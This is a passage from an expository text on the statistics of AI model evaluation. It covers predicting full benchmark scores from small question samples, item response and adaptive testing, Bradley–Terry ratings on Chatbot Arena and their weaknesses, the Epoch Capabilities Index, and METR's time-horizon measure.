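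Modellers can fairly reply that this objection also applies to averaging. The central-limit standard error for generalized accuracy assumes the same imaginary random draw, so an evaluator who reports "82% ± 2" has made that assumption without stating it. Averaging also requires a choice of weights. In the Claude example, pooling all the questions gives a score of 0.78, because reasoning questions outnumber coding questions by more than five to one, while weighting the two domains equally gives about 0.66. Neither figure is wrong, but the evaluator has to choose between them. NIST argues that evaluators should adopt a model explicitly and disclose its assumptions.

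This reply does not defend the assumption of normality, which the plain average does not require. It also does not cover benchmark accuracy, which an evaluator can estimate from repeated answers without assuming that the questions represent anything else.

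## Predicting a full benchmark from fifty questions

Running a large benchmark can take a lot of compute. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) cites 4,200 GPU hours for a single large language model on HELM, a collection of many tests. Other systems have usually taken the same benchmark already, and their results on each question are often public. Benchmark prediction uses these results to evaluate a new system with fewer questions. The earlier systems have answered all N questions. The new system answers only n of them, often 50 or 100, and the evaluator estimates the score it would have got on all N.

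The estimand is the score on a fixed benchmark, so researchers don't have to imagine a wider population of questions. This also makes the methods easy to test, because a researcher can take a system whose full score is known, hide all but 50 of its answers, and measure how far each estimate is from that score.

### Ways to use fifty answers

The plain mean of a random sample does not use results from the earlier systems. For a system that gets 75% of questions right, the standard error with 50 questions is 6.1 points. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times that, or 4.9 points.

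The anchor-point method chooses questions deliberately instead of sampling them at random. The evaluator groups questions that the same earlier systems got right, finds the most central question in each group, called the anchor, and asks the new system only the anchors. Each answer is weighted by the size of its group. With groups of 500, 300 and 200 questions, a system that passes the first two anchors and fails the third gets an estimate of 0.80. This works if the new system passes or fails all the questions in a group together, as the earlier systems more or less did.

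Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, added an item response model. They fit it much as in the running example, but give each system several abilities instead of one. Their first estimator, p-IRT, keeps the observed scores and fills in the rest with predicted chances of success:

p-IRT = (1/N) × (number correct among the n asked + sum of predicted chances for the other N − n).

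With 100 questions out of 14,000, almost all of this estimate comes from the model. Their second estimator, gp-IRT, therefore mixes it with the average over the sampled questions (weighted, if they are anchor points):

gp-IRT = λ × (sample average) + (1 − λ) × p-IRT.

The weight λ on the sample average is chosen by assuming that this average is unbiased with variance v, and that p-IRT has a fixed bias b and no variance. The mean squared error is then λ²v + (1 − λ)²b², which is smallest at λ = b²/(v + b²). With the running example's figures for 100 prompts, v = 0.0016 and b = 0.03, this gives λ = 0.36. The typical error is 0.024, compared with 0.040 for the sample average alone and 0.030 for p-IRT alone.

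The evaluator does not know b for the new system, so Maia Polo and colleagues estimate it by fitting the model to some of the earlier systems and checking its predictions on the others. If the new system is unlike all of the earlier ones and its true bias is 0.10, a λ of 0.36 gives a typical error of 0.066, which is larger than the plain mean's.

In tests by Maia Polo and colleagues, 100 questions per dataset were enough to estimate full scores to within about 2 points on average. For MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, that reduces the number of questions 140-fold. Most strategies also did well when tested on the most recent quarter of the systems on a public leaderboard, though many of these were probably not stronger than every earlier system. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that a rapid increase in capabilities could cause extrapolation errors, and recommend refitting the model periodically.

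### Regression on a random sample

In a simpler approach, Zhang and colleagues draw 50 questions at random and fit a regression across the earlier systems, predicting each system's full score from its 50 individual results. They then put the new system's 50 results into the fitted equation to predict its full score. They use ridge regression, which penalises large weights, because there may be almost as many questions as systems.

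A simplified version shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the regression uses only the share of correct answers in the sample, and the earlier systems' full scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which gives a variance of 0.0064. For a system near 0.50, the plain mean has a variance of 0.25/50 = 0.0050. Suppose 0.0014 of this arises because the sampled questions are easier or harder than the rest for all systems. The regression removes this part because the earlier systems' sample scores differ from their full scores in the same way.

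The other 0.0036 is specific to each system. Here the regression works like partial pooling, giving the new system's own result a weight of 0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.0036) = 0.64 and the earlier systems' average a weight of 0.36. The typical error falls by about a third, from 0.071 to 0.048.

Suppose the new system's true score is 0.80. Its own result still gets a weight of 0.64, so the estimates average 0.50 + 0.64 × 0.30 = 0.69. This is 11 points too low, almost twice the plain mean's typical error at that level.

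### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, ranging from 277 questions to the 50,000 images of ImageNet. They had complete results for at least 84 systems per benchmark by their own account, although their appendix lists 83 for six of the benchmarks. Besides the methods above, they tried:

- a search through 10,000 random samples for the one on which regression predicts best;
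- lasso regression, which selects the questions and their weights together;
- a "double optimisation" that does the same by gradient descent;
- principal component analysis (PCA), which fills in missing scores by assuming that a few underlying factors explain the whole table of results.

In the first experiment, a random three quarters of the systems were the earlier ones and the rest were the new ones. This is interpolation, because both groups cover the same range. In the second, the earlier systems were the worse-scoring half and the new ones were the top 30%, so every new system was stronger than every earlier one. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows average absolute errors in percentage points with 50 questions, and in brackets the change relative to the plain mean, averaged over benchmarks.

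| Method | New systems similar | New systems stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Anchor points, weighted | 4.9 (+4%) | 5.6 (+22%) |
| Anchor points with regression | 3.6 (−21%) | 13.4 (+211%) |
| p-IRT | 3.5 (−25%) | 5.1 (+16%) |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 (−30%) | 4.7 (+5%) |
| Ridge regression, random sample | 2.9 (−37%) | 13.6 (+203%) |
| Ridge regression, best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 (−42%) | 12.8 (+186%) |
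| Lasso | 3.6 (−22%) | 16.6 (+281%) |
| Double optimisation | 3.0 (−36%) | 8.2 (+86%) |
| PCA | 3.7 (−21%) | 14.9 (+225%) |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 (−30%) | 4.0 (−13%) |

Among similar systems, ridge regression on a random sample cut the error by 37%, more than any earlier method. Choosing the questions carefully added little. The search through 10,000 samples gained another five percentage points, and weighted anchor points did no better on average than the plain mean.

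The error of a plain mean falls with the square root of the sample size, so a 37% reduction is equivalent to using about 2.5 times as many questions. In Zhang and colleagues' averages, ridge regression has an error of 2.9 points with 50 questions, while the plain mean has an error of 3.3 with 100. These averages do not support their claim that the plain mean beats every other method when it has twice the data, even among similar systems.

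When the new systems were stronger, no method from earlier work consistently beat the plain mean, and most regression methods had about three times its error. More questions hardly helped. Increasing the number from 50 to 200 reduced the error of ridge regression only from 13.6 points to 11.1, whereas in the simplified example above the same increase would reduce the error from 11 to about 4.

Part of the reason is probably that the full regression gives each question its own weight. A question that every earlier system failed gets a weight of zero, because it cannot explain any difference between them. A stronger system may pass many such questions, but this adds nothing to its predicted score.

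The item response estimators did much better, at 5.1 and 4.7 points, probably because they estimate ability from the new system's own answers and the logistic curve doesn't confine that estimate to the range of the earlier systems. They were still slightly worse than the plain mean and required much more computation. On ImageNet, fitting gp-IRT took 29 minutes, while fitting ridge regression took 0.02 seconds.

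### Correcting the predictions

Augmented inverse propensity weighting was the one method that beat the plain mean in both experiments. When the new systems were stronger, it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It also uses ridge regression, but across questions instead of across systems. For each new system, the evaluator fits a regression to its 50 answers that predicts whether it gets a question right from which earlier systems did. This regression then gives a prediction for every question in the benchmark, and the estimate is

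(average score on the n asked) + ((N − n)/N) × (average prediction on the unasked − average prediction on the asked).

The average prediction over the whole benchmark is (N − n)/N times the unasked average plus n/N times the asked average. Substituting this in gives

(average prediction over all N) + (average residual on the n asked),

which is exactly the model-assisted estimator. The same 50 answers supply both the regression and the residuals, so the estimate may have the small bias described earlier.

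An example shows why this estimate suffers less when the new system is stronger than the earlier ones. Say the earlier results divide a benchmark into equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a random sample of 50 contains 30 easy ones and 20 hard ones. A new system gets 29 of the easy questions and 12 of the hard ones right, so the plain mean is 41/50 = 0.82. A regression that distinguishes only the two groups predicts success rates of 0.97 on the easy questions and 0.60 on the hard ones, and the estimate for the full benchmark is their average, 0.78. The earlier results are used only to sort the questions. Both success rates come from the new system, so it doesn't matter that no earlier system did as well.

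The sorting matters less, however, if the new system does about equally well on both groups. Zhang and colleagues give the largest possible reduction in variance as

ρ² / (1 + n/N),

where ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the new system's actual results. On large benchmarks this is close to ρ². The 30% reduction in error among similar systems corresponds to removing about half of the variance, and the 13% reduction among stronger ones to removing about a quarter. In the second case, 50 questions do the work of about 65.

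Predictions are poorer for stronger systems because the earlier results do not distinguish between questions that all earlier systems failed. The regression makes the same prediction for all of these questions, and the new system's results are most uncertain on them. The advantage also shrinks as the sample grows. With 200 questions, the reductions were 12% for similar systems and 2% for stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute these smaller reductions to the n/N term, since some of their benchmarks have only a few hundred questions.

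### Similarity between systems

Strength is only one way for a new system to differ from earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues measure similarity more generally by how often two systems are both right or both wrong, beyond what their scores alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

This similarity is averaged over all earlier systems. If one system scores 0.80 and another 0.60, and their successes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of questions. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.32. They can agree on at most 80%, which happens when the stronger system passes every question the weaker one does, and their similarity is then 0.55. A much stronger system therefore always counts as somewhat dissimilar.

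For nearly every prediction method, errors were larger for less similar systems, even after the researchers adjusted for how hard each score was to estimate. The plain mean did not have this pattern, but augmented inverse propensity weighting did, because its precision depends on the quality of the predictions. On ImageNet, it had a lower average error with 50 images than the plain mean had with 100, but the plain mean with 100 was better for the least similar systems.

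Maia Polo and colleagues also tested 40 systems that developers had tuned for fields such as code, biology or finance. These systems differed from the training systems but were not selected for being stronger. Anchor points based directly on earlier right and wrong answers did noticeably worse on them, while those based on item response parameters were only slightly affected.

### Ranking close systems

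An average error of 2 or 3 points may be acceptable for a rough score but too large to show which of two systems is better. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, presented at ICLR in 2026, measures how well a small set of questions ranks two systems depending on how far apart their full scores are. Earlier work had suggested using as few as 10 questions, but at that size no method could consistently rank systems 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro or 4 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard. With 25 MMLU-Pro questions and only instruction-tuned systems with 8 billion parameters, more than half of the pairwise comparisons were unlikely to match the full benchmark.

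Suppose two systems' true scores differ by 3.5 points, and on 30% of questions one system is right and the other is wrong. On a random sample of 10 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 17 points, and the better system scores higher only about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. With 250 questions, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, and the better system scores higher about 84% of the time.

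The study found that consistently ranking systems with fairly close scores often takes as many as 250 questions, and that with that many questions, random sampling is competitive with the specialised methods. The specialised methods therefore save the most questions when the evaluator can accept a rough answer.

### Choosing questions adaptively

More recent work makes a better case for item response models by choosing the questions during the test. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrow this from computerised exams. After each answer, they update the system's estimated ability θ and ask the question with the largest Fisher information,

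I(θ) = a² P(1 − P),

where a is the question's slope and P is the predicted chance of success. With a slope of 1, a question the system has a 50% chance of passing has an information value of 0.25, compared with 0.05 for one it has a 95% chance of passing. A weak system therefore gets easier questions than a strong one. Questions with shallow slopes, many of which have wrong answer keys, rarely appear. In tests of 100 MMLU questions, random samples contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average and adaptive ones 0.01.

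Hofmann and colleagues fitted the question parameters to 102 systems and tested the method on checkpoints saved at intervals during the training of six other language models. In one test, they predicted a checkpoint's rank on a second benchmark that measures the same ability. With 10 questions, plain accuracy on a random sample was off by 20.0 places on average, an item response estimate from random questions by 14.1, and the adaptive method by 10.1. With 500 questions, the adaptive method was off by 8.3 places and plain accuracy by 9.1. Adaptive scores also fluctuated much less from one checkpoint to the next, which helps developers monitor training.

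These checkpoints were different from the systems used for fitting, but not stronger. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that stronger systems pose a problem. All questions that no earlier system passed get the same maximum difficulty, so a test of a stronger system soon reaches these questions and has no basis for ranking them. Like Maia Polo and colleagues, they propose updating the fitted model regularly.

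The method also estimates a system's ability instead of its score on the full benchmark. The share of correct answers cannot be used as that score, because the method matches question difficulty to ability, so weak and strong systems both get about half their questions right. And because the questions are not a random sample, the evaluator has no unbiased average to correct the statistical model's estimate.

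Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the adaptive method to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly held out 10 systems at random, so the test systems were again different from the remaining ones but not generally stronger. They then compared the ranking from a few questions with the ranking from all of them. On AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 prompts covering many kinds of risk, the rank correlation was 0.91 with six adaptive questions and 0.73 with six random ones. With 38 questions, it was 0.94 for adaptive selection and 0.93 for random selection.

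The item response methods did not beat random selection on every benchmark. On HarmBench, which consists of direct harmful requests, random selection did equally well. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 questions, random selection needed about 556 questions to reach a correlation of 0.90, fewer than any other method. At 3,000 questions, its correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.82 for the adaptive method. Only 29 systems had taken SafetyBench, so the hold-out left 19 from which to estimate two parameters for each question. This may partly explain the result, although the adaptive method reached 0.90 on a biology test with equally few systems.

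Rankings also don't meet every safety evaluator's needs. On one of the six benchmarks, 67 of 77 systems responded safely more than 95% of the time. An item response model can spread these systems along an ability scale, but a developer deciding whether to release one of them will probably want its failure rate.

### Using the text of earlier answers

Right/wrong scores discard most of what a system writes. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) instead convert each stored answer into a vector that represents its content. They measure how far apart two systems' answers are on the same few questions and use these distances to place the systems on a low-dimensional map. They then predict the new system's score from its position among systems with known scores.

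They tested this on four HELM tasks, leaving out a whole family of related systems each time, so the held-out systems were different from the rest but not chosen for being stronger. With a single question from MedQA, a medical exam, the average error was 11.7 points, compared with 42.9 for the plain mean and 13.1 for guessing the earlier systems' average score without asking any questions. The gain at 16 questions is more convincing, with an error of 6.6 points compared with 8.7 for the plain mean. At 64 questions, the errors were 3.9 and 4.3.

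On the MATH task, where scores vary much more between systems, the plain mean was more accurate at 64 questions, with an error of 3.9 points against 7.0. A one-parameter item response model was more accurate than both, with an error of 3.1 points.

Helm and colleagues also prove that, with enough earlier systems, a prediction from the nearest neighbour on the map will be more accurate than the score on the sampled questions. The proof assumes that any new system will be close to some earlier ones, which is unlikely for a system well ahead of all the others. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) extends the approach to records in which the earlier systems did not all answer the same questions. This makes more old data usable, and a larger collection is more likely to include a close neighbour.

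Another approach is to estimate how reliable each prediction is. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which studies prediction across 133 benchmarks, does this partly by measuring how much different predictors disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but predictors fitted to results from the same earlier systems could agree and still be wrong about a system unlike those.

If the 50 questions are a random sample, the answers give a more direct check of whether the new system scores above the range of earlier ones. Suppose the best earlier system scored 0.65 and the new one gets 42 of 50 right. Wilson's interval for the new system's score runs from 0.71 to 0.92, entirely above the earlier range. A regression across systems would therefore be extrapolating, and the evaluator can report the plain mean or the corrected estimate instead.

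## Ranking models that did not take the same tests

In benchmark prediction, every system faces the same questions or a random sample of them, so the evaluator can always fall back on a plain average. In many other comparisons, AI models are introduced and retired at different times, face different opponents and take different benchmarks, so a plain average mixes a model's ability with the difficulty of its opponents and benchmarks.

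Suppose people compare the answers of two chatbots at a time and vote for the better one. Model X has met only a weak opponent and won 80% of the votes. Model Y has met only a strong opponent and won 55%. Raw win rates put X first, and more votes of the same kind would not change that. But suppose other votes show that the strong opponent beats the weak one 82% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses such links to put all four models on one scale. It gives each model i a rating θᵢ and sets

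P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

This is the logistic curve of the item response model, with an opponent in place of a question. If the weak opponent has a rating of 0, the strong one has a rating of about 1.5. X's rating is then log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and Y's is 1.5 + log(0.55/0.45) = 1.70. The model ranks Y above X and predicts that Y would win 58% of votes against X, although the two were never compared directly.

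### How Chatbot Arena uses the model

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known ranking of this kind, which is produced by a public website now called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes on 50 models. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs. Even if the votes were split equally among them, each pair would have only about 200 votes, and its win rate would have a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. The Bradley–Terry model replaces the 1,225 win rates with 49 ratings, measured relative to a fiftieth model whose rating is fixed at zero.

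Arena fits the ratings by maximum likelihood. Let yₙ be 1 if the first model of the pair wins vote n and 0 if it loses, and let Pₙ be the probability of a win under the formula above. The fit maximises

Σ [yₙ log Pₙ + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − Pₙ)].

Setting the derivative with respect to one model's rating to zero gives

number of votes the model won = sum of its predicted chances of winning.

The Bradley–Terry model sets ratings so that each AI model's expected number of wins, given the opponents it faced, equals its actual number. If every pair has met equally often, a higher-rated model has more expected wins, so ranking by rating gives the same order as ranking by wins. The two orders can differ only when some pairs have met more often than others.

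### What sandwich standard errors repair

Chatbots need not obey the formula, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge this. They rely on the results of Huber and White on misspecified models and report "sandwich" standard errors. For a single rating, with the opponents' ratings held fixed, the two formulas for the variance are

usual: 1 / Σ Pₙ(1 − Pₙ)

sandwich: Σ (yₙ − Pₙ)² / [Σ Pₙ(1 − Pₙ)]².

The usual formula calculates the noise in the votes from the model's predicted probabilities, while the sandwich formula estimates it from the prediction errors. If the model is correct, (yₙ − Pₙ)² averages Pₙ(1 − Pₙ) and the two formulas agree. If the true chance of winning is q rather than Pₙ, the squared error averages q(1 − q) + (q − Pₙ)², and the usual variance may be too small or too large.

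For example, suppose a model wins half its votes against each of two opponents, one rated 0 and the other rated 2, and the site picks the opponent for each vote at random. The model's fitted rating is 1, which implies win rates of 73% against the first opponent and 27% against the second. With 1,000 votes, the usual standard error is 0.071 and the sandwich standard error is 0.089. The sandwich standard error correctly describes how much the rating would vary if the site collected another 1,000 votes in the same way.

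The wider interval does not correct the predictions, which are still wrong by 23 points for both opponents. It is also valid only for the same mix of opponents. If the site picked the weaker opponent 90% of the time, the rating would settle at 0.16, far outside the original 95% interval of 0.83 to 1.17. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, the mix would affect only the rating's precision.

Arena more often picks pairs whose win rates are most uncertain. In simulations, this reduced the votes needed for a given precision from 6,800 to 4,400 for the pairwise win rates, and from 17,200 to 16,400 for the ratings. To keep this uneven sampling from shifting the ratings, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of picking its pair. In the example, the weights would bring the rating back from 0.16 to 1. The weighted ratings estimate the best Bradley–Terry fit to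 a schedule in which all pairs are compared equally often. That fit is well defined, but it still depends on which models are on the site.

Chiang and colleagues also checked the coverage of their intervals and found it close to the intended level. Because nobody knows the true ratings of real models, they had to use votes simulated from the Bradley–Terry model itself. The check is therefore little evidence of how good the coverage is when real votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

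### Results that one rating cannot describe

Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of votes, B beats model C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. No set of ratings can reproduce this, because A would have to rank above B, B above C, and C above A. If each pair is compared equally often, each model wins half its votes, so all three get the same rating and the rating model predicts 50% for every pair.

The error is larger if A and C have never been compared directly. Ratings of 1.69, 0.85 and 0 then imply that A would beat C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Because these ratings fit the existing votes perfectly, no test of fit on those votes could reveal the error.

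Cycles like this can arise when models have different strengths and users ask for different things. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. This shows that the win rate between two models depends heavily on the prompts, though it does not show that cycles are common on Arena.

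### Counting wins under random pairing

If the pairing is random, a ranking needs no rating model at all. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, define the score of an item as its chance of beating an item drawn at random from the whole field,

τᵢ = (1/n) Σ Mᵢⱼ,

where n is the number of items, Mᵢⱼ is the chance that i beats j, and Mᵢᵢ is set to ½. This score exists whether or not the results contain cycles. In their design, each pair gets r opportunities to meet and takes each one with probability p. The expected number of wins for item i is then pr(nτᵢ − ½), so the items with the highest scores also have the most expected wins. Differences in schedule are only chance, and they average out.

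Shah and Wainwright prove that counting wins is close to the best that any method can do. Suppose the goal is to find the top k items, and let Δ be the gap in score between the k-th item and the next. If

Δ ≥ 8 √(log n / (npr)),

the count picks the wrong set with probability at most 1/n¹⁴. If the gap may be as small as one seventh of the square root, then for any method there are win probabilities under which it fails at least one time in seven. This lower limit holds even when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so assuming that model cannot improve the rate at which the required gap shrinks with more data.

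A model-based method may still improve on the count by a constant factor. With 50 models and 200 votes per pair, the theorem guarantees success for gaps above 16 points and rules it out in the worst case for gaps below 0.3 points. Between those limits, the theorem does not determine whether a model-based method would do better than the count.

Shah and Wainwright also ran simulations with 500 items, comparing the count with Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley–Terry data. Both methods found the top 125 items when the data followed that model. Spectral MLE failed when they added a single item that always beat the top quarter and always lost to the rest, and it often failed when the votes came from two groups with opposite preferences. The count succeeded in both cases. These results are evidence against Spectral MLE more than against Bradley–Terry ratings in general, because all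 pairs were compared equally often, so ordinary maximum-likelihood ratings would have produced the same order as the count.

Live leaderboards do not meet the condition of random pairing. Arena chooses some pairs more often than others, and a new model never meets one that has already retired. Inverse-probability weights can correct for unequal pairing without a rating model. Chiang and colleagues use them to give an unbiased estimator of each pair's win rate, and averaging a model's win rates over all opponents would then estimate τᵢ. But the weights require every pair to have some chance of meeting. The evaluator must either leave pairs that cannot meet out of the target or predict their results with a model such as Bradley–Terry.

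### Private tests, unequal exposure and retired models

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Arena votes and 243 models to see how the site departs from the conditions its ratings need. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and the team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

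The most serious finding in "The Leaderboard Illusion" is that Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. The paper counts 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release. Choosing the best of several noisy scores biases the published score upwards. If the versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 11 points, the best of two will be about 6 points too high on average, the best of 10 about 17 and the best of 27 about 22.

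Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error, which is an ordinary amount of noise. Even so, a developer who could discard the lower score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The paper's simulations are less consistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

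Part of any such gain may be real, because if the versions differ, the highest-scoring one probably appeals more to Arena's voters. Publishing that version is not misleading in itself. The part due to luck would disappear if Arena rated the released model only on new votes, and would shrink as Arena added new votes to the old ones. This kind of selection would bias a plain win rate just as much, so it is not an argument for or against the Bradley–Terry model.

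The findings on exposure are more directly relevant to the model. In its written policy of December 2024, Arena promised a consistent sampling rate across models and reserved the right to retire a model after 3,000 votes under certain conditions, such as when two newer models in the same series had arrived. Singh and colleagues found that between January and March 2025 some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, while the highest share for the developer Reka was 3.3%. They also found that Arena had nearly stopped collecting votes on 205 models without announcing it, although its official list of retired models had only 47 entries.

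If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, unequal exposure makes some ratings more precise than others but does not bias them. Retiring models causes bias when the prompts change, as they did on Arena. For example, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on another, and users gradually move from the first kind to the second. B wins 55% of their matches if D stays for equal amounts of both, but its recorded win rate stays at 90% if D retires before the change. In the full simulation, retiring D halfway through changed the order of all four models.

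Retiring models can also remove the comparisons that connect other models. If the models split into two groups that have never been compared with each other, or one group has won every comparison with the other, the maximum-likelihood ratings do not exist, because the votes do not limit how far apart the two groups' ratings can be. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every private score, limiting the number of private versions, retiring models evenly and returning to the sampling rule that Arena's own researchers proposed.

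### How few votes decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set is impossible, so the method approximates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the ratings exactly. The exact refit ensures that any reported change is real, but the search can miss smaller sets.

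| Data | Comparisons | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The two leaders on Chatbot Arena were preview versions of GPT-4. Both influential votes were losses by one of them to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have more influence in the Bradley–Terry model because a vote moves a rating roughly in proportion to yₙ − Pₙ, the difference between the result and the predicted probability of a win. A loss when the loser had a 95% chance of winning counts almost twice as much as a loss to an equally rated opponent, whereas a plain count of wins would treat them the same.

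These results are less alarming than they sound. If a model wins 70% of 5,000 votes, its number of wins has a standard error of 32, so a lead that depends on two votes is statistically a tie. The basketball ratings were also more fragile than most of the AI leaderboards. Huang and colleagues attribute the stability of MT-bench to its expert voters and carefully written questions. But MT-bench included only six models, and they also found that rankings are more stable when ratings are further apart.

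Arena publishes ranks that allow for uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so models with similar scores can share first place. Huang and colleagues found that removing a few votes could change these ranks too, for example by turning a sole leader into a joint one. Any ranking rule with a cutoff is this sensitive for models close to the cutoff, and the intervals themselves would hardly have moved.

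### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmark scores present the same problem with tests in place of opponents. Developers stop running old benchmarks once models score near 100% on them, and early models never took the new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI updates as new scores appear. They apply the item response curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so the predicted score of model m on benchmark j is

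sₘⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼ(Cₘ − Dⱼ))),

where Cₘ is the model's capability, Dⱼ is the benchmark's difficulty and αⱼ is its slope. If one model scores 80% on a benchmark of difficulty 0.5 and another scores 30% on a benchmark of difficulty 2.5, both with slope 2, their capabilities are 1.19 and 2.08. The average score again gives the wrong order.

Ho and colleagues choose the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. They fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. They keep only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, because benchmarks are linked through models that took several of them.

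In cross-validation, which hides some scores and predicts them from the rest, the formula explained 86% of the variance, with a typical error of about 10 points. The estimated capabilities also predicted an outside measure, METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both a capability estimate and a time horizon, then tested it on the others. It explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

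These checks support the index as a summary of general progress. They are weaker evidence about missing scores, because cross-validation can only test predictions of scores that somebody has reported, and developers may have left out benchmarks on which their models do badly. Ho and colleagues looked for a related problem by fitting the formula separately to recent benchmarks that leading developers report and to ones they do not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For comparison, capabilities at the frontier increase by about 0.55 units a year.

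The index also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is not true. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. When two models have similar capabilities but different specialities, their order depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

The formula gives every benchmark score the same weight, so a model's estimated capability depends partly on how developers divide questions into benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 80% on one benchmark and 60% on another, both with difficulty 0 and slope 1. Ignoring the penalty, the best fit is a predicted score of 70% and a capability of 0.85. If somebody splits the second benchmark in half and the model scores 60% on each half, the predicted score falls to 67% and the capability to 0.69, even though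 the split adds no information about the model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark this way essentially doubles its weight.

Ho and colleagues suggest fitting future versions of the index to results on individual questions, which many benchmarks do not publish. Splitting a benchmark would then not affect the index, but the longest benchmarks would dominate unless the analyst chose other weights. They also tested how much the selection of benchmarks matters by refitting the index 100 times, dropping random benchmarks each time. The estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits, so the overall trend seems much less sensitive to these choices than the order of closely matched models.

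## METR's time horizon

The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index have no meaning outside the index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take humans. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's chart of rising horizons is now among the best-known in AI. METR estimates each horizon from a fitted curve rather than measuring it directly, and the choice of curve matters more as systems approach the limits of METR's tasks.

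### From attempts to a curve

The version of the task suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they range in length from about a second to just under 30 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new results, contractors with about five years' experience attempt the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, and METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

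Each AI system attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a separate curve for each system,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t. This is the logistic curve of the item response model, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success declines. If β = 0.6, doubling the length of a task reduces the odds of success by about a third.

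Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

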